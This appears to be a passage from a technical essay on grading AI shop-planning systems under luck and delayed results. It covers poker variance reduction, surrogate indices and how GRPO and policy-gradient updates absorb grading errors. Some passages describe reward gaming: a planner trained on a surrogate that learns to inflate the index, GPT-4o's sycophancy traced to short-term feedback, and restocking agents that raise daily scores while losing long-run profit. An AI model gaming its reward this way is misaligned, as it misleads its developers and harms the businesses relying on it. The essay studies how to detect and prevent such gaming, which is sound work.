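With the half-correlated town, the best c is 0.5, which reduces demand's variance from 400 to 300, whereas subtracting in full did not reduce it at all. In the shop example, demand has a correlation of 0.8 with the results of a given plan, so adjusting for a perfect measure of demand would leave 36% of the results' variance of 625, or 225. A count of visitors to the town centre that had a correlation of 0.9 with demand would leave a variance of about 301, and the grader would need 67 runs.

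Profits from earlier years can also help remove the effect of differences between crews. If the crew has not changed and demand is independent from year to year, adjusting for last year's profit reduces the 139 runs to 121, and adjusting for the average of the last four years reduces them to 105. An advantage of using past profits is that the plan cannot have influenced them.

### Valuing a poker hand before and after each card

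Subtracting luck is harder when it arrives in many small pieces and the importance of each piece depends on what came before. A good card matters more in a hand with a lot of money at stake. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, handle this with a series of corrections, one for each chance event:

1. Before the match, the evaluator chooses a value function, which is a rule that estimates how many chips any position is worth on average.
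2. Whenever the dealer turns a card, the evaluator averages the estimates over all the cards that could have come, weighted by their odds. This is the value before the card.
3. The evaluator subtracts the estimated value after the card that did come.
4. The evaluator adds all these differences to the chips the player won or lost.

**correction for a card = estimated value before it − estimated value after it**

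If a position was worth 2 chips before the card and 9 after it, the correction is −7, and the evaluator counts 7 chips of the player's result as luck.

Poor estimates don't bias the result. The value before the card is defined as the average of the possible values after it, so the corrections average zero however inaccurate the estimates are. Suppose a grader of shop plans thinks that good or bad demand raises or lowers profit by only 4, when the true figure is 20. The correction removes 4 and leaves 16 in either direction, which reduces the variance from 400 to 256. If the grader gets the direction wrong, the correction leaves 24 and the variance rises to 576. The plan's average result is the same in both cases.

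AIVAT also corrects for a player's own random choices when the evaluator knows the player's strategy. It averages over all the private cards that player could have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way whichever ones they were. Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em in which a program played against itself. The last column shows the number of hands needed for equal precision, derived from the standard deviations.

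| What the evaluator uses | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won or lost | 25.96 | 100% |
| Corrections for cards only | 21.29 | 67% |
| The same, plus averaging over private cards | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

Correcting for the cards alone reduces the number of hands needed by a third, and the rest of the tenfold reduction depends on knowing one player's strategy. The tenfold figure is therefore a poor guide to tests with human crews, because nobody can list the probabilities of everything a crew might do. It is a better guide to tests with a frozen AI executor, since a developer can often compute how likely each of its actions was.

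How much AIVAT reduces noise also depends on how accurate its value function is. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game used in research, Burch and colleagues had almost perfect value estimates for a program playing itself, and AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 99.8%. When the opponent instead called or raised at random, the estimates no longer fitted the game well, and the reduction was between 48% and 75%. Using both players' strategies reduced it less than using only the stronger player's, so correcting for more luck with badly fitting estimates can add noise.

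In matches against people, AIVAT has changed conclusions. The poker program Pluribus lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 88. After AIVAT's corrections, the result was an average win of 48 thousandths, with a standard error of 25. Another program, DeepStack, beat all 11 professionals who finished 3,000 hands against it, and Schmid reports that AIVAT made ten of the 11 results statistically significant. Claudico's 80,000 hands were inconclusive partly because its average loss was only about a fifth the size of DeepStack's average win.

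### Choosing the correction after seeing the results

AIVAT is proven to be unbiased for any value function chosen without looking at the luck it will correct. Kim and Sandholm showed how large the error can be otherwise by adjusting the value function on the 10,000 Pluribus hands until the corrected results varied as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to have won more than 2 big blinds per hand, with small standard errors. Poker players consider 0.1 an immense win rate, and the players cannot all have won, because one player's winnings are another's losses.

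By adjusting the value function, Kim and Sandholm could then make any player seem to have won or lost, both with overwhelming statistical significance. They conclude that evaluators must fix the value function before seeing the data. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and stress that the original Pluribus result was correct.

A grader of shops could make this mistake unintentionally. After a disappointing year for plan A, the grader could easily remember the roadworks outside three of its shops and forget that a rival closed near two others. The grader should decide which shocks to correct for, and by how much, before the results come in. If the size of a correction has to be estimated from data, the data should come from other shops. In a later experiment, Kim and Sandholm similarly divided the hands into ten parts and corrected each part with a value function trained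 on the other nine.

That experiment also tested a way to further reduce the number of hands needed, by giving less weight to hands where the value function's estimates were less certain. The raw results had a standard error of 88. Unweighted corrections raised it to 99, while weighted corrections lowered it to 75. That reduction is equivalent to using 43% fewer hands than with unweighted corrections, or about 27% fewer than with no correction. However, weighting can introduce bias if the uncertain cases differ from the rest. Kim and Sandholm estimated that this bias was small in their data. It might not be small for shops, because the estimates would be least certain for unusual shops, where a plan may do particularly well or badly.

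### Dividing a whole run into skill and luck

A developer who wants to train a planner needs to know which of its decisions helped, as well as how lucky the whole run was. *Skill or Luck?* derives an identity that divides any result into the two. It treats chance as the moves of an imaginary player called nature, and it uses the average result the planner can expect from each situation if it carries on as usual, V(s). Each step starts in situation s. The planner makes decision a, collects a reward r (which may be zero) and ends up in situation s′. Leaving out any discount for later rewards, the two effects are:

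- **effect of the decision:** A = r + (average of V over the situations that could follow) − V(s)
- **effect of nature's move:** B = V(s′) − (average of V over the situations that could follow)

The average over possible situations cancels when the two are added, which leaves A + B = r + V(s′) − V(s). Over a whole run, the rewards add up to the result. Each V in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the starting value remains:

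**result = starting value + sum of the decisions' effects + sum of nature's effects**

Suppose a planner starts a shop on plan A (worth 10) or plan B (worth 4). The year then turns out good (+20) or bad (−20). Halfway through, the planner either cuts prices or leaves them alone. A price cut adds 8 in a bad year and subtracts 4 in a good one. If the two possibilities at each step are equally likely, the average result is 8.

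In one run, the planner chooses plan A, which raises the expected result from 8 to 11. A bad year lowers the expected result to −6. The planner cuts prices, and the shop ends the year at −2. In the other run, the planner chooses plan B, the year is good, and the planner also cuts prices.

| | Plan A, bad year, price cut | Plan B, good year, price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 8 | 8 |
| Choice of plan | +3 | −3 |
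| Demand | −17 | +17 |
| Price cut | +4 | −2 |
| Result | −2 | 20 |

The second shop finished 22 ahead, but the planner's decisions added 7 in the first shop and lost 5 in the second. If the developer used the raw results as rewards, training would favour the worse decisions in this pair.

Nature's effect here is AIVAT's correction for a chance event with the sign reversed. In poker, the evaluator knows the odds of every card, while *Skill or Luck?* estimates everything from past runs. It looks for values and effects that add up to the observed results, while requiring nature's effects to average zero over what could have happened next. The method therefore needs a model of those possible outcomes, and learning one takes extra computation. *Skill or Luck?* tests the method on five simplified video games. Including nature's effects made no difference in games without randomness, but in games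 with randomness the programs learned best when the method separated out both kinds of effect.

### Learning which events were luck

Mesnard and colleagues' method has to learn which facts about a run count as luck, such as Megan's strength in the football example. A neural network converts the record of a whole run into a summary. The network is trained so that the summary helps predict the result, but a second network cannot use it to predict which action the learner took.

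In a simple test, the learner had to match a number and received a noisy reward. Ordinary training did much worse as the noise increased, while the new method was hardly affected. With very little noise, the new method did somewhat worse because traces of the action remained in the summary, so it attributed some of the learner's success to chance. If the summary reveals the action completely, the method attributes every result to chance and the learner stops improving, which Mesnard and colleagues compare to learned helplessness.

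A grader of plans can use the second network's task as a check. If the developer assigned plans at random, a simple model should not be able to reliably predict a shop's plan from the shocks it suffered. If it can, the plan partly caused at least one of those shocks.

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replay a finished run with some of its decisions replaced, keeping the original chance events wherever the replay still matches the original. They average over many choices of which decisions to replace, which gives each decision a share of the credit. These shares are called Shapley values, after a method for dividing winnings fairly among a team's members.

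The researchers tested the new method on a task with 100 steps. The first decision leads to either a "skill" branch, where the last decision determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, or a "luck" branch, where a coin toss determines it. A learner that can't connect the last decision with its reward tends to choose the luck branch. Without added noise, several older methods did at least as well as the new method. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3, three times the largest reward, the new method beat them all.

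Assigning credit to a decision by substituting others requires replays, which a developer can get from a simulator but not from a real shop. The credit also depends on which decisions are substituted. Li and colleagues tested this in a small game where the player has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the substitutes were random moves, every step received similar credit, apart from a decline after the door. When the substitutes came from a program that could already walk to the goal, the steps after the door received almost no credit.

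### Odds that nobody knows

A poker evaluator can rely on every card left in the deck being equally likely to come next, but nobody knows the odds of a good year for shops with that certainty. Suppose a grader comparing two plans assumes good and bad years are equally likely, when 60% are good. If a good year raises both plans' results by 20 and a bad year lowers them by 20, the corrections are wrong by an average of 4 for both plans, so the comparison is still fair.

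The error matters when demand affects one plan more than the other. If demand changes plan A's result by 30 and plan B's by 10, their true averages are 16 and 6, because good years are more common. The corrected averages are 10 and 4, so the grader underestimates plan A's lead by 4. Adding more shops would not fix this. Comparing shops within the same year doesn't require knowing the odds of each kind of year, but it covers only the kinds of year in which the plans were tested.

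### Lapses that the plan caused

Some setbacks that look like a crew's bad luck are caused by the plan, so they shouldn't be treated as chance. If a shop assistant falls ill in the middle of a relaunch, the planner is presumably not to blame. But if the assistant resigns because the plan requires late evenings, the resignation is part of the plan's effect.

Suppose a resignation lowers a shop's result by 20. Three shops in ten have a resignation under plan A, and one in ten under plan B. Without resignations, plan A's result would be 6 higher than plan B's. Resignations lower the average result by 6 under plan A and by 2 under plan B, so plan A's real lead is 2. A grader who adds back 20 for every resignation would report a lead of 6.

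The grader can instead correct for the difference between a shop's actual loss from resignations and the loss expected under its plan. For plan A, the grader adds 14 to the result of a shop where someone resigned (the 20 it lost minus the expected 6) and subtracts 6 where nobody did. For plan B, the grader adds 18 or subtracts 2. These corrections remove the noise from resignations, and because they average zero for each plan, the lead stays at 2.

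But the grader has to know the odds of a resignation under each plan from a source other than the shops whose results they are correcting. If they estimate a plan's odds from those same shops, the corrections add up to exactly zero, and the plan's average is no more precise than before. Shocks that the plan cannot influence don't have this problem, because the grader can also use the shops with the other plan to estimate how common they are.

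Comparing how often an event happens under each plan can show whether the plan affects it, but this takes a lot of shops. With 20 shops per plan, the grader would expect about six resignations under plan A and two under plan B, a difference that could easily be chance. If the grader is unsure, leaving the event in the result is safer. It requires more runs, but wrongly removing the event biases the grade however many runs there are.

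### Shocks that a good plan survives

A plan may have no effect on whether a shock happens but a large effect on how much damage it does. Suppose one shop in ten floods each year, and a flood costs a shop 50. Two plans are identical except that one includes insurance, which costs 2 a year and covers the whole loss. Floods cost an uninsured shop 5 a year on average, so the insurance saves an average of 3 a year.

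A grader who leaves out the flooded shops, or adds back their losses because nobody can control the weather, will see only the cost of 2. Training on those grades would favour plans without insurance, spare stock, backup suppliers or cash reserves, since these all look like waste in a year when nothing goes wrong.

The identity in *Skill or Luck?* avoids this mistake because it measures luck against the average result of the chosen plan. The grader adds 45 to the result of an uninsured shop that floods and subtracts 5 from the result of one that stays dry. This removes the luck of which shops flooded, but the plan without insurance still averages 3 less because it left shops unprepared for a flood.

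Keeping credit for robustness is much harder when everyone has the same luck. Suppose a bold plan earns 30 in a good year and loses 26 in a bad one, while a cautious plan earns 12 and 2. If good and bad years are equally common, the bold plan averages 2 and the cautious plan averages 7. But if the developer tests both plans in a single good year, the bold plan wins by 18 in every town. Comparing shops within the same year doesn't help, because it subtracts the same amount from both plans' results.

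Correcting each result using the plan's own average would give the right answer, but the grader has to estimate how the bold plan would do in a year nobody has seen. Suppose the grader guesses that it would lose only 2 in a bad year. The grader then expects it to average 14, subtracts 16 for the good year, and gives it a grade of 14, still well ahead of the cautious plan. In a bad year, this correction would produce a grade of −10. The two grades average 2, which is correct, so the method is unbiased over many years. But a developer who trains the planning service after one good year would still be training it to write bold plans.

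## Grading plans whose results arrive late

Testing for several years would eventually show how the bold plan does in a bad year, but it would give the developer few chances to learn from the results. If results take a week, the developer can train the planning service on one batch of plans, see what the new version writes and train it again, up to 52 times a year. Each round takes three years if the results do. Testing a thousand shops at once makes each round's grades more precise but doesn't add rounds.

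Later results also include more luck. Suppose plan A earns 6 more than plan B in the first year and the same afterwards, and the grader has already removed crew differences. With one year of demand, the grader needs 89 runs of each plan, as before. Three independent years triple the noise variance, so using the three-year total requires 267 runs of each. Subtracting known shocks would reduce both numbers. Waiting can also reduce the number of runs needed if the plan's benefit keeps growing. If plan A earns 6 more every year, the gap after three years is 18, and 30 runs of each plan are enough.

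By the time a grade arrives, the developer may have replaced the planner that wrote the plan. The grade can still be accurate, but it is less useful for training if the new planner would never write a similar plan. The plan may also no longer be good advice. For example, a business that did well by opening an online shop may not have the same success with that plan once every competitor has one.

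### Plans that change along the way

Few plans stay unchanged for three years. Suppose the service writes a plan in January, revises it in May because sales are poor, and replaces it the following year. The final profit results from all three versions. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the same problem, based on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Many of the platforms' long experiments test a product that engineers keep updating, so these experiments measure the effect of a sequence of changes. Isolating the long-term effect of each change is still an open problem.

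The planning service revises plans when things are going badly, so comparing shops that got a revision with shops that didn't would be misleading. A developer can instead randomly assign shops to two versions of the service and let each version revise its own plans. This grades each version fairly, including its revisions, but it doesn't grade any single plan. To grade the May revision, the developer could toss a coin for each shop where the service proposes one, and leave about half of those shops on the January plan. That is acceptable only if it is unclear which plan is better for the shop.

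### The results that come in first

A developer in a hurry might grade whatever results are already in. This is risky because successes and failures can take different amounts of time to show. Suppose plan A needs a large investment. Shops that can't afford it fail within months, while the others take two years to earn the money back. Plan B starts with a big sale, so its successes show early and its failures emerge slowly as customers drift away. If 100 shops try each plan, the records after one year might look like this:

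| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Shops that will succeed in the end | 60 | 50 |
| Successes known after one year | 15 | 30 |
| Failures known after one year | 30 | 10 |
| Success rate among known results | 33% | 75% |

Plan A is better but looks less than half as good as the other plan. If both plans had plan A's timing, the known success rates would be 33% and 25%, which are much too low but rank the plans correctly. So early results are most misleading when the plans differ in how quickly they fail or succeed.

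Systems that learn to forecast news events face a similar problem. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes forecasts one evening, looks up the outcomes the next evening and uses them to train the model. Over five days, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no available outcome at the scheduled time, and the system discarded those questions. If events that run late tend to turn out differently from events that finish on time, the model learns from a biased sample.

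Leaving out unresolved questions can even give away the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 collection of resolved questions, the answer must be no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another were easy to answer for this kind of reason.

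Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* by testing only on questions that were originally due to close before they assembled the data. A grader of plans can likewise include every shop that started at least three years ago, whatever happened to it, but the grades then won't cover newer plans.

### Milestones and other early signs

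A developer who can't wait that long can grade plans on milestones, such as whether the shop had 50 new regular customers by June. A milestone is a surrogate, an early measurement that graders use in place of a late outcome. The simplest surrogate is often an early reading of the outcome itself, such as profit in the first six months.

An early reading of a plan's results can work well as a substitute for the final ones. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the experts agreed that more elaborate surrogates often fail to beat an early reading. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. But that comparison covers only two months and only the decision whether to launch a change. To judge whether a plan is worth its cost, a developer also needs to know the size of its effect.

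### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. Their method uses two sets of records. One comes from a recent experiment, where the late outcome is still missing. The other comes from older cases with known late outcomes, and it doesn't need to show who received what. For the shops, the method would work like this:

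1. In the older records, the grader works out how well early measurements, together with facts about the shop before the plan, predict three-year profit.
2. The grader uses that rule to predict three-year profit for every shop in the new experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. The grader compares the average prediction for shops with plan A and shops with plan B.

Suppose that in the older records each extra thousand dollars of early sales predicts 0.2 thousand of extra three-year profit, and each extra regular customer predicts 0.3 thousand. If plan A brings in 10 thousand more in early sales than plan B and 20 more regular customers, then:

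**estimated gap in three-year profit = 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 8**

The answer is right on average under three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that nothing unrecorded affects both which plan a shop gets and its results. Random assignment guarantees this. *Surrogacy* means that once the grader knows a shop's early measurements and starting characteristics, knowing its plan would not help predict its profit. This fails if a plan damages the shop's reputation in a way that early sales don't show. It also fails if something unrecorded, such as an energetic owner, raises both early sales and later profit, because the rule then attributes to early sales some profit that was due to the owner. *Comparability* means that the early measurements predict profit in the new shops just as they did in the old ones.

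Athey and colleagues prove that these two sets of records alone cannot show whether all the assumptions hold. They therefore tried the method on a programme whose long-term effect they already knew. In the late 1980s, California tested a job-training programme called GAIN on people receiving welfare. In Riverside county, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

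Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and built an index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places, ignoring who had received training there. The early measurements were quarterly employment, earnings and welfare payments.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far (points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
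| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, and its large early effect faded. A reading at six quarters would have had the right sign but been nearly double the true effect. The index was close to the true effect at that point, seven and a half years before the full results.

It is less clear that anyone could have known at the time to trust the six-quarter figure. With one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points, which was badly wrong despite a standard error of only 0.3. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. The comparability assumption also failed a test that used the full results, since long-term employment in Riverside was about 1 point lower than the early data predicted.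 This error did little harm, probably because an error that is similar for everyone cancels when the grader subtracts one group's average from the other's.

Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. An index that had worked for plans to relaunch shops would provide some evidence about the next relaunch plan, but not much about a plan for a new payroll system.

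### A surrogate that hid a deadly effect

Some patients have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors hoped that suppressing these extra beats would prevent sudden deaths. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) tested this with drugs including encainide and flecainide. It randomly assigned only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs had already succeeded on that measure in everyone who took part.

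After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. The researchers did not know how the drugs caused the extra deaths. The count of extra heartbeats failed as a surrogate for survival because the drugs affected survival in some way that the count did not capture. Someone grading the drugs on that count would have rated them above the placebo.

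### Training a planner on a surrogate

Nobody designed those drugs to improve patients' heartbeats without improving their survival. Training a planner on a surrogate is riskier because it reinforces any plan that raises the surrogate, even if the plan does nothing for the outcome.

Suppose a voucher scheme adds 40 regular customers who leave when the vouchers run out, and costs the shop 5 over three years. The scheme scores 0.3 × 40 = 12 on the index above, which overstates its value by 17. If one in 50 of the service's plans includes vouchers before training, the index is too high by an average of only 0.34, and a check of those plans would probably find nothing wrong. If training on the index then raises the share to 80%, the average error becomes 13.6.

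Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. They suggest adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the seller's website. This makes the index harder to game, though a planner could still learn to raise both measures without increasing purchases.

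Sigerson and colleagues describe how Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The experts considered such reversals rare, though more common with changes to content quality, pricing and aggressive charging in games. A shop planner can similarly suggest exaggerated advertising or deep discounts that bring in money now but reduce income in later years. The rarity of reversals among ordinary product changes is therefore only mildly reassuring about a planner that has trained on the surrogate itself.

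Work on language models provides some direct evidence that early results can mislead. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) reports that, in early attempts to improve how AI agents restock a business, optimizing scores for restocking single items raised the daily scores but lowered profit over 90 days, because each morning's orders affected later ones through delivery fees, ageing stock and shared cash. Users' immediate approval can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes a flattering version of ChatGPT partly to too much weight on short-term feedback.

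To catch this, the developer can randomly choose some shops before their plans start, follow them for the full three years and keep their results out of the index. Half should get plans from the trained planner and half from an older version. If the index shows the trained planner ahead by 12 but the full results show no lead, training has mostly taught the planner to raise the index. With crew differences removed, about 52 shops in each half are enough to detect an error of 13.6.

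The cases to follow for years have to be chosen at random because the ones people happen to follow that long are unusual. Platforms tend to end experiments early when the effects are very large, good or bad, so they have little long-term evidence about their worst ideas.

Full follow-up takes as long as the delay the index was meant to avoid, and by then the developer may have trained the planner on the faulty index many times. The developer can check sooner whether an index based on the first six months correctly predicts profit after one year. This would catch the problem with the vouchers if they ran out in month eight, but not a plan whose harm takes two years to appear. The developer can also start a new group of follow-up shops with each version of the planner and limit how much it trains the planner between full results.

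### Learning from events that have already happened

Developers of forecasting systems avoid most of the waiting by asking a language model about events that have already happened but are more recent than its training data. *OpenForecaster* explains that the model has no information about these events, so predicting them is like predicting the future. A developer can ask about something that happened last month, give the model only older information, and grade the answer immediately.

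Turtel, Franklin and colleagues did this with 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 that they generated automatically. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. With an outcome of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the main part of the reward was:

**reward = −(probability − outcome)²**

A forecast of 70% receives a reward of −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. Over many questions, a model gets the highest reward by giving accurate probabilities. Training reduced the average squared error from 0.215 to 0.190 when the researchers combined seven forecasts per question. The error was 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, and 0.151 for the market's prices.

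Later work improved on this. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reduced a larger model's error from 0.247 to 0.179 on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size that had not had this training. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search for its own evidence. It finished ahead of all four frontier models in the paper's test, though only marginally ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. These results show that language models can learn from noisy real-world outcomes if there are thousands of them.

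### Why old plans cannot be replayed

A plan is supposed to change what happens, while a forecast usually doesn't affect the event it predicts. A widely believed prediction that a bank will fail can be an exception, but a forecast that a model makes today cannot change what happened last month.

A developer can use one outcome to grade every forecast of an event, but only the one plan that was carried out. Suppose a model gives four forecasts for the same event, of 20%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.64, −0.25, −0.09 and −0.01. If a planner writes four plans for one shop, the shop can carry out only one, and the other three have no result. Old records have the same gap, because they show how a shop did with the plan it used but not how it would have done with a new planner's plan.

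Grading every version of a revised plan by the same final result may be unfair, because each version may have affected that result. For example, each version of a relaunch plan may have affected the profit. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents by grading predictions from several dates against the same final outcome, which is fair because none of the predictions affected the outcome.

A developer could still use old plans by training a model to forecast their results, then grading new plans by its forecasts. But the forecasts can be accurate and still rank plans wrongly. In the earlier example where head office sent plan A mostly to struggling shops, the better plan had the worse average. A model trained on those records would forecast accurately as long as head office kept choosing plans that way, but grading by its forecasts would favour the worse plan.

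If the developer had assigned the old plans at random, the model's forecasts could serve as grades for similar plans. The forecasts would still be substitutes for actual results, so a planner trained on them could learn to write plans that the forecaster overrates.

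## What noisy and biased grades teach a planner

A grade changes a planner only through the training update the developer makes with it. The update rule determines which grading errors cancel out over many plans and which the planner learns.

### From grade to update

A planner built on a language model has some probability of writing each possible plan for a given request. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make some plans more likely and others less. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, give the standard policy-gradient rule, which for a single plan amounts to:

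**change in parameters = step size × (reward − baseline) × ∇ log π(plan | request)**

Here π(plan | request) is the probability that the planner writes this plan for this request, and the last term is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability. The baseline is a forecast of the reward that ignores the plan, such as the expected profit for this kind of shop. The update makes a plan more likely if its reward beats the baseline and less likely if it falls short.

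Suppose a planner writes plan A or plan B with equal probability, and the baseline is 7, halfway between their values of 10 and 4. On average, plan A beats the baseline by 3 and plan B falls short by 3. Both differences push the planner towards A, because making B less likely makes A more likely. But crew and demand together shift each result by 5 or 35 in either direction. Both shifts are larger than 3, so half of all single updates push the planner towards B.

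This luck cancels out over many plans if it is unrelated to which plan the planner wrote. Its contribution to the average update is then the average luck multiplied by the average of the last term in the rule. That second average is always zero because the probabilities of all possible plans add up to 1, so the planner can't make some plans more likely without making others less likely. For example, a boom that adds 20 to every result leaves the average update unchanged.

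Luck does make each update less reliable. An update based on 100 plans would still push the planner towards plan B about 12% of the time, compared with less than 1% for an update based on 400 plans.

Developers of language models often use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same request, and an "advantage" takes the place of reward minus baseline:

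**advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards**

For example, suppose the planner writes four plans exactly as good as plan A, and they go to four similar shops, each with a different one of the four possible combinations of luck. The results are 45, 15, 5 and −25, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 25. The advantages are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4, so training makes the first plan more likely and the last one less likely, although the two plans are equally good. If the developer assigns plans to shops at random, such mistakes cancel out over many groups.

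Forming a group from real shops requires several similar shops, and any differences between them add noise. A developer who has too few can forecast each shop's baseline instead.

### What dividing by the spread changes

Subtracting the group's average does not change the average direction of the update. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can.

*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with pass/fail grades on a single request, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes only the size of the average update. But the size changes by different amounts for different requests, and *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this can change the direction of the total over many requests. The same can happen with profits. Suppose a style of plan raises profit by 6 in shops with volatile results and lowers it by 2 in steady shops.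 With equal numbers of both, it raises profit by 2 on average. If the groups' standard deviations are 25 and 5, the division turns the gain of 6 into 0.24 and the loss of 2 into 0.40, so training moves away from a style that helps on average.

The division also hides the size of rare disasters. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. Suppose a risky plan earns 6 nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 60, for an average of −0.6, while a safe plan always earns 4. The risky plan wins 90% of their comparisons. After the division, losing by 64 counts only as much as winning by 2, so training favours the risky plan.

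Bereket and Leskovec found a similar effect in models that predict random outcomes. They trained Qwen3-4B to estimate the probability that disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments. With GRPO, the model's stated probabilities were off by an average of 29 percentage points, compared with about 4 without the division. Once a model leans towards one outcome, the rewards for its predictions vary more when the other outcome occurs, so the division shrinks the penalty for a confident mistake. For the same reason, Turtel and colleagues dropped the division when they trained their forecasting model.

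Grading errors also cause problems in groups where all the answers are equally good. With correct pass/fail grades, such a group produces no update, because every answer matches the average. These groups are common: *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 59 to 64% of groups in early runs on the household game ALFWorld had the same outcome throughout. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) calculates that if a grader wrongly fails one in ten correct answers, the grades will differ in 57% of groups with eight correct answers. If one answer is wrongly failed, it gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35 each. Without division by the group's standard deviation, these figures would be −0.875 and +0.125, so the division nearly triples an update that is due entirely to a grading error.

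There is a good argument for the division in mathematics. If only one of eight attempts at a hard problem succeeds, the division gives that rare success more weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that GRPO improved on the hardest problems in a simulation where the version without division stalled. But the argument holds only if the rare success reflects a good attempt, so leaving out the division is safer when a planner's rare successes are mostly luck.

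### Training on winners

A simpler way to train a planner is to have it imitate only the plans with the best results, but this teaches it to favor risky plans.

Suppose a planner writes 50 copies each of two plans. One is a gamble that scores 60 one time in ten and −10 otherwise, for an average of −3. The other is steady and always scores 5. If a developer keeps only results above 20, about five gambles remain. A planner that imitates them will always gamble, and its average result will fall from 1 to −3. More data doesn't help, because every result above 20 would still come from a gamble. The policy-gradient rule avoids this mistake because it also uses the roughly 45 gambles that lost. With those included, the gambles average 4 below the overall average of 1, and the steady plans are 4 above it.

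A popular family of methods made this mistake in the early 2020s. The best known, Decision Transformer, learns from old records which actions usually went with which total reward. When asked for a high reward, it takes the actions that went with such rewards in the records. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this fails when the choice is between a safe action that always gives a reward of 1 and gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the records contain equal numbers of each action, a third of the runs with a reward of 1 came from that gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however many records it learned from.

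Their remedy, called ESPER, sorts the recorded runs into clusters by what the player did. It trains the sorting so that knowing a run's cluster doesn't help predict the environment's random moves. It then labels each run with its cluster's average reward instead of the run's own reward. On three games where the best possible average was 1, ESPER scored 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81, compared with −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57 for Decision Transformer.

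In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compare an action that has a 1% chance of a reward of 100 with one that always gives 10. Imitating the best run means choosing the first action, which averages only 1. Their method also learns a summary of each run that leaves out the environment's luck, and picks the summary with the highest predicted average reward. They criticize ESPER for ignoring randomness in the rewards themselves and because it can blend two very different behaviours that have the same average.

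Both remedies do the opposite of Mesnard and colleagues' method, whose summary keeps information about luck and leaves out the learner's action. A developer of a planning service could apply the idea behind the remedies by grouping similar plans and averaging their results before deciding which to imitate.

Later work tries to compare alternatives under the same chance events. *Look Back* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to estimate how a run would have gone with different actions but the same chance events. Sakib gave all attempts in a group the same schedule of tool failures while training a small AI agent. This raised final success by an average of 5.1 percentage points over three pairs of training runs, but learning speed missed the target Sakib had set in advance. When the noise came from grading errors instead of tool failures, sharing it across attempts made almost no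 difference to learning speed. The benefit is not guaranteed, since Sakib also constructs a case in which sharing chance events makes the rewards easier to compare but the updates noisier.

### When the best plan disappoints

The plan with the highest grade tends to be worse than its grade suggests, even if every grade is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this for decisions in general in *The optimizer's curse*. This happens because the option with the highest estimate is usually one that was overestimated by chance.

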